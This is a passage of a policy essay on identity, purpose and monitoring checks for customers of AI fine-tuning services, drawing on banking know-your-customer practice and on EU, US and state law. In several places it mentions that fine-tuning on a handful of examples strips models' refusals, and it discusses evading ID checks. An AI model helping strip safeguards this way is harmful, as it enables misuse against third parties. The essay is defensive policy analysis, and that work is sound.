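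Checking a customer's identity and stated purpose does not reveal their intent. Someone with a genuine passport can upload a training file meant to remove a model's refusals, and an honest firm that weakens refusals by accident will pass the same checks.

The bank next identifies the people who own or control the company, commonly anyone with a stake of 25% or more. In fine-tuning, the equivalent is whoever decides what the model will learn and who will use it. That person may not own any of the company that holds the account. Without this step, an offender could register a company and pass a registry check the next day.

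The bank then asks what the account is for. A bakery's account should show many small payments and few transfers abroad. A fine-tuning service could likewise ask what a model is for and compare the answer with the training file. Customers can easily lie, but one who said "tax advice" and uploaded 500 answers about breaking into networks would have to explain the difference. The question also helps honest customers with alarming data, such as the organisation whose violence classifier failed Microsoft's check.

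After opening an account, a bank watches for activity that doesn't match what the customer told it. A hosted service can do the same as long as the model stays on its computers. BlueDot Impact describes a version in which cloud companies would look for customers using far more computing power than their stated project needs. That might expose someone secretly training a large new model, but it would be a poor way to find harmful fine-tuning, because training an adapter takes so little computing power.

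Finally, the bank reports suspicious activity to the authorities. If an AI company did the same, its records could reach an investigator who can demand bank and network records. This works only if the earlier steps have produced something to report.

### What AI companies ask for

OpenAI announced its main check in April 2025. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* that organisations would need to provide someone's government-issued ID to use certain future models. The company now runs separate business and identity checks and asks for one or both, depending on the product. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists what a business may have to supply, including its legal name, tax or registration number, official documents and a description of its activities or intended use. OpenAI may compare these with official registers and screen the applicant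 for risk.

For the identity check, a person photographs an original ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open a new account after a ban.

These checks partly cover the first four banking steps, but they do little to verify individuals. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan said that OpenAI's check focused on the organisation and not on each user. She thought today's threats also required profiling users. A verified company name may still leave an investigator with hundreds of employees to consider.

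Anthropic asks for much the same documents when a customer wants certain capabilities or when its routine checks require it. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic sets how long Persona keeps them and can look at the records when needed, for instance to review an appeal. Police with a valid legal demand could therefore presumably get a verified name from a Claude account that had gone through the check.

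### Trusted access to hacking skills

Trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities withheld from the public, have the fullest checks. OpenAI started one for cybersecurity in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added higher tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

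The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Approved users with Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals from two of the GPT-6 models, but the stronger Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. Customers need further approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from approved network addresses.

Customers also sign terms that require them to describe their use truthfully, report any change to it, and tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect misuse. They may not share or sell their access without written consent. If a violation leads to a claim against OpenAI, the customer pays. In the application form, OpenAI concedes that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

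Anthropic's programme has three tiers, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
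| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for evidence of what they do. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials must have been in business for at least a year and employ two testers with recognised certificates. It must also provide a client reference, contract or test report from the past 12 months, with confidential parts blacked out. An offender could forge any one of these, but faking a whole business takes time and money. Anthropic and the US government jointly review specialized applications.

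Z.ai ran a trusted-access programme only briefly before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their strongest hacking models. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, later listed 410,074 downloads in one month. Z.ai vetted none of these downloads, some of which will be repeats by the same people.

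### Does any of this apply to fine-tuning?

Hardly any identity and purpose checks on customers cover fine-tuning. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides to verification and trusted access don't mention it, and Anthropic's models are no longer open to new public fine-tuning.

The clearest exception was reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini, which was open only to verified organisations, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*. Greenblatt (2025), in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, describes uploading pictures of an ID and a face and being approved immediately. That speed suggests nobody at OpenAI considered what the training was for.

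Supervised fine-tuning was easier to access. McKay reported in *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that every paying customer could use it on GPT-4.1 nano. Yet supervised fine-tuning on ten examples had removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. OpenAI may have intended the ID check to protect its more capable reasoning model, regardless of what customers did with it. OpenAI is now winding the service down, so the check has little left to protect.

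Microsoft has also restricted some fine-tuning by model, listing reinforcement fine-tuning as generally available for o4-mini but only in private preview for GPT-5. A private preview lets a company choose its customers, though it may choose them for commercial or technical reasons.

Z.ai has a rule that explicitly mentions fine-tuning and applies to companies that host its GLM-5.3 model. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian IT company noze, only the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has a plain MIT licence. The full model's licence adds a condition for businesses that let others run or fine-tune it with real control over inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any 12 months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before commercial use.

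The clause gives Z.ai some say over how the largest cloud companies offer its model. The threshold exempts smaller hosts, which may have the fewest staff to screen customers. Z.ai also decides what the review covers, so the clause doesn't guarantee that a host will check anyone's identity.

### A tiered scheme

A provider could decide how thoroughly to check a fine-tuning customer by scoring each job on the model's capability, how much control the customer has over training, and whether the customer can download the trained model. Asking every customer for identity documents and a business plan would be excessive, since most are harmless and many train weak models.

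| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in dangerous subjects | No stronger than models anyone can download | Somewhat stronger | Much stronger |
| Freedom over training | Customer supplies examples | Customer also supplies a grader | Customer writes the training objective |
| Access to the result | Stays on the provider's computers | Customer can download the weights | |

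The comparison with downloadable models matters because refusing an applicant accomplishes little if they can download an equally strong model and train it themselves. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only months, so a closed model that scores 2 at release could drop to 0 within a year, and the provider should then relax its checks. The provider would have to score each dangerous subject separately and use the highest score, because open-weight models may catch up in hacking before they do in biology.

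A customer's control over training matters because it makes screening harder. A service can inspect the training examples, but a customer who writes the training objective can make the same examples teach the model something else. Downloads also matter because the provider can't monitor a model after the customer downloads it, so any check it would normally make during use has to happen beforehand.

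| Total | What the provider checks |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | A working payment method and contact details, plus automatic screening of the data and the finished model |
| 2–3 | All of that, a verified person or organisation, and a stated purpose to compare with the data and later use |
| 4 | All of that, the real owners, named users, evidence of the purpose, and an employee's review of the job |

A flag from automatic screening would move a job up one tier, which suits a system that produces many false alarms. The one absolute rule would be that nobody could download a model that scores 2 for capability. Releasing such a model, even to a well-documented customer, would risk making it public, and nobody could then recall it.

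The points are a judgement, and a provider could reasonably weight them differently. Giving less weight to a customer's own training objective, for example, would make access easier for researchers but screening harder. A provider would also have to score the whole series of jobs behind a model, since otherwise a customer could stay in a low tier by training in small steps.

#### A student

A student wants to fine-tune a small open-weight model on nineteenth-century letters and download it. The job scores 0 for capability, 0 for freedom and 1 for the download, so the student needs only a payment card. An ID check would inconvenience the student and add very little safety.

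Suppose the student is writing a thesis on how refusals fail, and the training file contains harmful requests with compliant answers. The score is still 1, but screening flags the file and moves the job up a tier. The student passes the identity check, but this doesn't confirm their purpose, because an offender might also claim an interest in safety research. A supervisor's confirmation through an official university address would be better evidence. The provider could also keep the finished model on its own computers and delete it when the project ends. That would probably be enough for the thesis, and it would prevent a dishonest applicant from keeping the model.

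#### A hospital

A hospital wants to fine-tune a leading closed model to write discharge letters, using a grader that its doctors designed. The job scores 2 for capability, 1 for the grader and 0 for access, for a total of 3. The hospital's identity is easy to verify, and its purpose is plausible and specific.

A hospital's risks as a customer are mostly internal. One of its thousands of staff, or someone using a stolen password, could use the account for something other than its stated purpose. Knowing that purpose makes misuse easier to notice, because a model for discharge letters shouldn't receive requests for malicious code. Questions about fatal drug doses would be much harder to judge, since a toxicology department asks them too.

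Patient privacy complicates human review. The hospital could remove names before uploading the letters, or the provider could let its reviewers see only the examples that caused a flag. If the hospital wanted to download a model instead, it would have to choose a weaker one.

#### A reseller with unnamed clients

A reseller offers fine-tuning to clients whose names it treats as trade secrets. The reseller passes every check on its own business because it is a registered company with honest owners and a good payment record. But the provider cannot learn from these checks who will choose the training data or use the models.

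Anthropic's cybersecurity programme requires approved firms to get separate permission to serve clients. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff operate the model and deliver finished work, and for some tightly restricted products, but not yet for products that let a firm's customers write their own prompts. A client who supplies training data has at least as much control as one who writes prompts, so by the same reasoning an unnamed client shouldn't be able to order a high-scoring job.

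The reseller could verify its clients itself and give the provider a permanent code for each one instead of a name, promising to release the name on a lawful demand. The provider could then score and monitor each client separately. Google now accepts similar anonymised user IDs from resellers. The arrangement depends on the reseller's honesty, so the provider should test some of the records. If the reseller refused even this arrangement, the provider could still accept jobs that score 0 or 1, since those require no verified identity.

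### Where the checks would fail

Forged documents are the obvious weakness of identity checks. OpenAI and Anthropic reject photocopies and screenshots and may require a live selfie. These measures stop casual forgery, but determined applicants can try again. If a check catches 90% of forgeries and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times with different papers has a 41% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). OpenAI's limit of one account per person helps when applicants use a real face and name, but less when they invent them.

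Faults in a company's verification software can also make a customer's verified status unreliable. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It hasn't said whether the problem let in people who should have failed.

Identity checks also don't stop someone who steals an account that has already passed them. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes proving who someone is from protecting their account afterwards. OpenAI set a deadline of 1 October for individual Daybreak members to register a physical security key, which a thief can't get by stealing a password. Anthropic makes organisations in its Defense tier replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that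 tier. These are good measures against the kind of theft behind Storm-2139, and fine-tuning services could adopt them without asking customers for identity documents.

ID checks and security keys don't keep an offender out when the account's owner cooperates. Money launderers pay people to lend them bank accounts, and an offender could similarly pay someone to pass an ID check and hand over the security key. Investigators would then have a real person to question, who might lead them to the offender or might know only a nickname. Monitoring the account for activity that doesn't fit the customer's stated purpose would have a better chance of detecting the arrangement early.

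Customers can also go elsewhere. If checks at one company turned away 60 of 100 would-be offenders, but 45 of those moved to a laxer service or an open-weight model, misuse at the company would fall by 60% while total misuse would fall by at most 15%. Some of the 45 would end up with weaker models, which is a gain as long as closed models stay ahead. For a model that anyone can download, checking customers mainly provides a better record of those who still choose a hosted service for convenience.

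### What banking experience suggests

Research on banking gives little reason to expect large effects from such checks. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients identify the real owners. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries, asking for help forming a company. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens, which have the worse reputation, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. A KYC rule can thus exist almost everywhere and still fail because the firms that should apply it often don't.

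Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the whole system of anti-money-laundering controls affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs over a hundred times as much as the authorities recover. These figures depend on rough estimates of how much criminal money exists, and they cover far more than identity checks. Money recovered also understates the controls' success because it leaves out crimes they deterred. Even if the true effect were ten times as large, it would still be small, at less than 1% of criminal finances.

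Purpose checks may work better in AI than in banking, though no published study has tested this. A fine-tuning service can read the training file and query the finished model, whereas a bank transfer looks much the same whether it pays for flour or for drugs.

The burdens of these checks are easier to foresee. If 2% of 100,000 customers needed the top tier and each review took five hours, a provider would need about five full-time reviewers. Honest applicants would also have to wait. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks but warns that high demand is making decisions take longer.

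### Objections

#### Privacy

Many developers dislike giving an AI company their identity documents. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, one objected to a list of information that included facial biometrics, tax forms and data from the user's device. Another wanted to try reinforcement fine-tuning but found the risk of supplying an ID "a smidge too high". These worries are sensible, since people can't change their faces after a data breach as they can their passwords. BlueDot Impact adds that verification links a person's real name to whatever they have told the model.

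Keeping customers' identity records separate from their fine-tuning records would reduce the privacy risk. Persona already holds the identity-check images for Anthropic. Under a stricter arrangement, the fine-tuning service would receive only a code for each customer, and the name would be available on a lawful demand. A low tier that required no documents would spare most people the check. Monitoring is harder to make private. Anthropic requires data retention from most members of its cybersecurity programme to look for misuse, and a fine-tuning service would need to keep at least some training data for the same reason.

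#### Exclusion

Document checks shut out people whose documents a company doesn't accept. OpenAI takes IDs only from a list of supported countries, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions. In *Organization Verification Policy*, an OpenAI forum user asked whether a Russian ID would disqualify its holder even outside Russia. Anthropic also puts independent researchers at a disadvantage to companies by offering individuals only its lowest tier.

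Part of the checking is a judgement about risk rather than a review of paperwork. The early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists, among its reasons for refusing an organisation, the chance that someone could divert the organisation's access or force it to hand that access over. An honest firm could therefore be refused because of the country it operates in, which it can do little about.

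The best way to accommodate people without an acceptable passport is to allow other kinds of proof. A university, an employer or a known open-source project could vouch for them, and would risk its reputation by doing so carelessly. Applicants also need a way to correct mistakes, and a human appeal would be worth the expense. Anthropic lets unsuccessful cybersecurity applicants reapply after seven days, while OpenAI won't override a verification result or explain the details. Withholding the details makes the checks harder to evade, but it is unfair to anyone the system has mistaken for someone else.

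#### Market power

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks give a few companies more control over who can build on their models. A provider could reject a customer for being a rival, or use the customer's stated purpose to learn which products it planned to launch. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its cybersecurity programme at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A start-up that depended on such access would have little protection against a mistaken decision.

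Large providers can also afford reviewers more easily than small ones, so strict checks might drive small competitors out. A shared verification company would lower that cost. A provider could also publish its criteria, let an outside body hear appeals, and separate the staff who review purposes from those who develop products. These remedies would help, but the underlying imbalance would remain because the provider would still own the model. This is a good argument for keeping requirements light in the lower tiers and for dropping checks once a comparable open-weight model exists.

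### Sharing warnings between companies

An offender banned by one provider can apply to another the same day. If the first provider shared a warning, the second could look more closely. Companies could do this without sharing names, by comparing scrambled codes made from payment cards or ID numbers, or by sharing features of a harmful training file so that others could recognise it. Anthropic's distillation case shows the value of sharing information, since other companies had seen some of the same actors.

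The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the obvious place to organise this. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That agreement could cover a new way of hiding harmful training data or a pattern common to fraudulent accounts. The Forum didn't announce a shared register of banned customers, and there are good reasons to be cautious about building one.

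The main reason is that mistakes would spread. In the earlier example, automatic audits flagged 56 malicious jobs and 999 harmless ones. Suppose human reviewers then cleared 95% of the harmless jobs and confirmed 80% of the malicious ones. About 50 harmless jobs and 45 malicious ones would remain flagged, so more than half of the warnings would concern innocent customers. For a small business, a mistaken ban by one company would be a nuisance, but being banned by every company could force it to close.

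Companies could limit the harm by using warnings only to prompt checks, never to justify refusing a customer. Each warning should include the evidence and expire after a set time, and the customer should be able to challenge it unless that would ruin a police investigation. The companies would also need legal advice, because competitors that exchange information about customers may break privacy or competition law.

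Warnings about methods carry fewer of these risks. If one provider finds a disguised file that its screening missed, it can describe the trick to the others, who can then test their own screening against it without learning anything about the customer. Providers could also send such warnings to smaller services outside the Forum, where a rejected applicant may well try next.

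## What the law requires of providers, hosts and people who modify models

AI companies' customer checks are almost entirely voluntary. As of December 2026, no AI law in the European Union or the United States appears to require a fine-tuning service to verify who its customers are. The EU has a rule for people who modify models, but it exempts nearly all fine-tuning. A US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers never took effect. An EU ban that began to apply on 2 December affects makers of harmful models most directly, but it covers only sexual abuse material.

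### The European rule on modifiers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document the model. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

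The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes another company's general-purpose AI model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a person, called a downstream modifier, becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model.

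A modifier who can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. A modifier who exceeds it has to document only the modification and its data, unless the original model carried systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on the full safety duties for the modified model and must notify the Commission.

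The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the test and described the test as "primarily forward-looking". It reasoned that the original provider can't be expected to foresee how a modification large enough to meet the test would change the model's risks. This implies that the original provider of a systemic-risk model should foresee smaller changes, including cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals. EU law therefore deals with small modifications mainly through the original provider, who has to consider them before publishing the weights.

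The one-third figure isn't an absolute limit. The Commission describes it as indicative, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Removing the refusals from a very capable model takes almost no computation but could significantly raise its systemic risk, so the Commission might argue that whoever did it had become a provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule more rigidly, with modifiers becoming providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. A modifier who relied on that answer would have a good defence.

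The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the one-third test is in the Commission's guidelines, not in the Act, and the Commission doesn't appear to have revised them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

#### Hosted services, model libraries and hobbyists

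When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the service provider counts as the one who modified it. The European Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. The provider of a closed-model service keeps the weights, so it would find it hard to shift responsibility to the customer. A customer who downloads the fine-tuned weights seems much more likely to count as the modifier.

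When a developer uploads a model to somebody else's repository, the provider is the developer, not the website that stores the model. The Act also defines supplying a model as something done in the course of a commercial activity, even if the model is free. A hobbyist who posts a stripped model for fun may therefore also fall outside the provider rules, however much computation the change used.

### How far fine-tuning falls below the line

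A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training a language model at

6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is there because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the algorithm works out the correction. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

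A modifier of this model would become a provider at a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose a customer fine-tunes all its weights on 10 million tokens, which is a fairly large job:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

The job is 500,000 times too small to meet the test. The customer would have to train on five trillion tokens to meet it.

| Training on the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens processed | Operations | Distance below the line |
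|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples of 200 tokens, read five times | 10,000 | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | 500 million times |
| A fairly large fine-tuning job | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 500,000 times |
| A specialist model trained on a large technical library | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 500 times |
| A second round of pretraining | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | At the line |

The costs differ by the same factor. If a data-centre processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the 10-million-token job costs about $6 and reaching the threshold costs about $2.9 million. The fixed threshold for people who don't know the original model's training compute would be 3.3 × 10²² operations for this model, still about 8,000 times more than the job uses.

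A compute threshold can cover a company that trains somebody else's model so heavily that it becomes a substantially new product. Such a company may have added abilities that the original developer never tested, and it can afford to write the documentation. The threshold can't cover the removal of refusals, because that takes so little training. Fine-tuning on the ten examples that undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023 would resemble the first row of the table. Some methods edit the weights directly and need hardly any training.

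Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the harm depends on what someone trained the model to do, which the amount of computation doesn't measure. To catch the 10-million-token job, the Commission would have to set the threshold at less than one part in 1.5 million of the original computation. Nearly every business that fine-tunes a model to match its house style would then also count as a provider.

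Merging two models by combining their weights takes almost no computation, but the Commission counts the computation used to train both towards the merged model's total. Two unrelated models like the one in the example would total 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations, above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. It is unclear whether the Commission would apply this rule to a hobbyist's merge, or how it would count two models that share a base model.

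### A European ban with no compute threshold

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados.

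These bans apply regardless of the amount of training. Nobody may put a system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to generate such material. A person who fine-tunes an image model for this purpose and sells access to it breaks the law even if the training took ten minutes.

A system made for other purposes can also break the ban if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider also has to respond when people get past the safeguards. But this part of the ban applies only if users can get the material "without requiring significant technical modification", and the European Union has not settled whether fine-tuning counts as significant. A developer could argue that retraining a model is a technical modification. A regulator could answer that it isn't significant if an amateur can do it in an evening with a downloaded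 adapter. The regulator's argument seems stronger for models whose safeguards are known to fail after a little training, but no court has decided the question.

Open-weight releases aren't exempt, but regulators are supposed to consider how a model was released when judging which corrections are reasonable. A company running an image generator on its own website could be expected to monitor it and block repeated abuse. The developer of a downloadable model might only be able to publish a safer version and warn people about the old one.

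The bans apply to AI systems, a term that normally means a model together with the software that lets people use it. Someone who posts only a file of weights might therefore claim to have published a component rather than a system. The Act also doesn't treat people as "deployers" when they use AI privately and non-professionally, so criminal law would apply instead to someone who makes such images at home for personal use. The ban on child abuse material allows legitimate safety testing where national law does, which gives researchers some protection.

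The EU has no similar ban on text models modified to stop refusing requests. Such models have many lawful uses, and the forbidden output would be much harder to define.

### The US proposal on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required these companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

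The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, called for the identity checks, and Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, added the reports on AI training. Both drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency, so cloud companies wouldn't have had to verify Americans.

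Every customer would have had to supply a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses they used. The company would have had to verify the identity of any foreign customer, and of anyone who controlled that customer or owned at least 25% of it. It could have chosen its own methods, and would have had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Foreign resellers would have had to run equivalent checks, and a US company would have had 30 days to drop a reseller that didn't. The reseller requirement would have helped with the problem described earlier, in which the provider knows only the intermediary.

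The proposal never became a binding rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as not finalised in a March 2025 copy, and there is no sign of a final rule since. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order seems to remain in force, so the department could still finalise the rule on identity checks.

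#### Would it have covered small fine-tuning jobs?

The identity checks would have applied to jobs of any size. A foreign customer would have needed verification to rent even one processor for an hour, whether they used it to train an adapter or host a website. The rule covered services on which customers can run software they choose, which clearly includes rented servers. It probably doesn't include a service like OpenAI's, where the customer uploads a file and the company runs its own training program. The people most likely to misuse hosted fine-tuning of a closed model could therefore have avoided the checks.

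The reporting duty is harder to interpret. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which plainly includes fine-tuning. But companies would have had to report only the training of a "large AI model" that met technical conditions the department had yet to set. A small model would never have qualified. Fine-tuning one of the largest open-weight models on ten examples might have counted if the conditions had concerned the computation used in pretraining, because the model would already have met them, but not if they had concerned the size of the new training run.

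Even in the first case, the reporting duty would have applied only if the cloud company knew, or had reason to know, about the job, which is unlikely for a short adapter job on rented processors. The duty would have worked much better for a training run that used thousands of processors for weeks.

Some people who commented on an earlier draft doubted that even the identity checks would work, because they thought capable attackers would evade them. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but predicted that the measures would be ineffective, create privacy risks and make US cloud companies less competitive. The objection about competitiveness is reasonable, since a foreign customer who disliked the checks could rent similar machines elsewhere.

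US export controls still give cloud companies some reason to ask customers questions. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a law firm's account of 2025 guidance, explains that a company may need a licence if it knows its services will help train AI models for customers based in China and certain other countries. The guidance reflects concern about military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, and would do little about a fraudster in any other country.

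### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, all aimed at large developers. Their main requirements concern the developers' own safety work and don't include identifying customers or keeping customers' training files.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The model in the example above was trained with about a sixteenth of that computation, so SB 53 wouldn't apply to it.

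The law counts computation that a developer spends on fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ total, and it requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. But a person counts as a frontier developer only if they used, or intend to use, that much computation themselves, so a customer who briefly fine-tunes a frontier model doesn't become one. The duty to report on modified versions also seems designed for the developer's own updates, not for thousands of private versions that customers make through its service.

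California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also includes unauthorised access or changes to a frontier model's weights that result in injury or death. A fraud committed with a fine-tuned model would almost never qualify. Even if someone was hurt, the developer might argue that it authorised the change by selling the customer a fine-tuning service or publishing the weights under a permissive licence. Members of the public can also report incidents, but a victim would seldom know which model was involved.

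New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. The short deadline could help with tracing, because a provider that must investigate within three days is more likely to find its logs intact. Lawmakers rewrote the act to resemble California's law, so it probably treats fine-tuned versions similarly.

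Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is that large frontier developers must undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, which Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own published rules. If those rules included screening fine-tuning jobs, the audit might show how well the screening works, which outsiders currently have little way of knowing, but a company could avoid that scrutiny by committing to less in its rules.

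### Who is liable when the trainer is unknown?

The rules so far mostly let a government fine a company. A victim who wants compensation has to rely on liability law, which the European Commission expressly leaves out of its guidelines. Courts have decided very little about fine-tuned models, so the likely arguments come from general rules.

| Possible defendant | Argument for liability | Main obstacle |
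|---|---|---|
| User | Used the model to commit the harmful act | The victim has to find the user |
| Training service | Ran the job and could have inspected it | It may have screened the job with reasonable care |
| Base developer | Released a model whose refusals were easy to remove | Somebody else made the harmful change |
| Host | Kept offering the model after a warning | The model itself may be legal |

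The user is the easiest person to hold responsible, because someone who sends fraudulent emails is guilty of fraud whoever trained the model that wrote them. Not knowing who trained the model matters most to a victim when the user is also unknown or has no money. A victim in the United States can sometimes sue unnamed defendants and ask the court to order companies to hand over records that may identify them. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 began as a suit against ten unidentified people.

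A training service is the next most plausible defendant, because it had the file and could have stopped the job. Its position would be weak if an automatic check had flagged the job and nobody had reviewed it. If the check had passed a disguised file that the best available methods also miss, the service could argue that it had acted as a careful company would. A company that audits every job and stores the results also creates evidence against itself, which gives it a reason not to do so. A law could reduce this disincentive by protecting services that follow an approved screening standard.

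The base developer's responsibility depends largely on how foreseeable the misuse was. Anyone who publishes an open-weight model today knows that people will remove its refusals, probably within days, but courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a crime that a stranger committed with an altered product. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm.

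The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim of a defective product won't have to prove that its maker was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as the maker of the modified version. If nobody in the EU can be identified as responsible, the victim can ask a distributor to name the maker or the distributor's own supplier, and the distributor may become liable if it doesn't do so within a month. This gives commercial suppliers a reason to know where their models came from, and is the closest that EU law comes to dealing with models whose trainer is unknown.

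However, it covers only death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not money lost to fraud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably includes many of the models in public libraries that have been stripped of their safeguards. A victim would also have to show that the model was defective, which could be difficult if its maker intended it to answer every question.

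Hosts have the most protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores other people's material generally isn't liable for illegal content unless it knows about the content and fails to act promptly. Ignoring a warning about a model can therefore make the host liable only if the model is illegal, and a text model that doesn't refuse requests usually isn't. US law also protects websites from many claims over information that others provide, though it is uncertain whether a court would treat a file of model weights as information in that sense.

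### Keeping records under data-protection law

Tracing fails if a service deletes its records before a victim comes forward. The US proposal would have required services to keep records for two years after an account closed or fell out of use, so an active customer's records would never have expired. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose two years to give police time to request the records.

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and requires the company to delete the data once it no longer needs it for that purpose. The AI Act doesn't override these limits. The European Union restated in July that its privacy laws apply to personal data processed under the Act.

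A company also needs a legal basis for holding the data. If EU or member state law required a fine-tuning service to keep identity records, that duty would be enough. Without one, the service has to rely mainly on its legitimate interest in preventing misuse and show that this outweighs the customer's privacy. A US rule wouldn't count, because the GDPR recognises only legal obligations under European law. Companies that keep good records voluntarily therefore take on more legal risk than they would if European law required those records.

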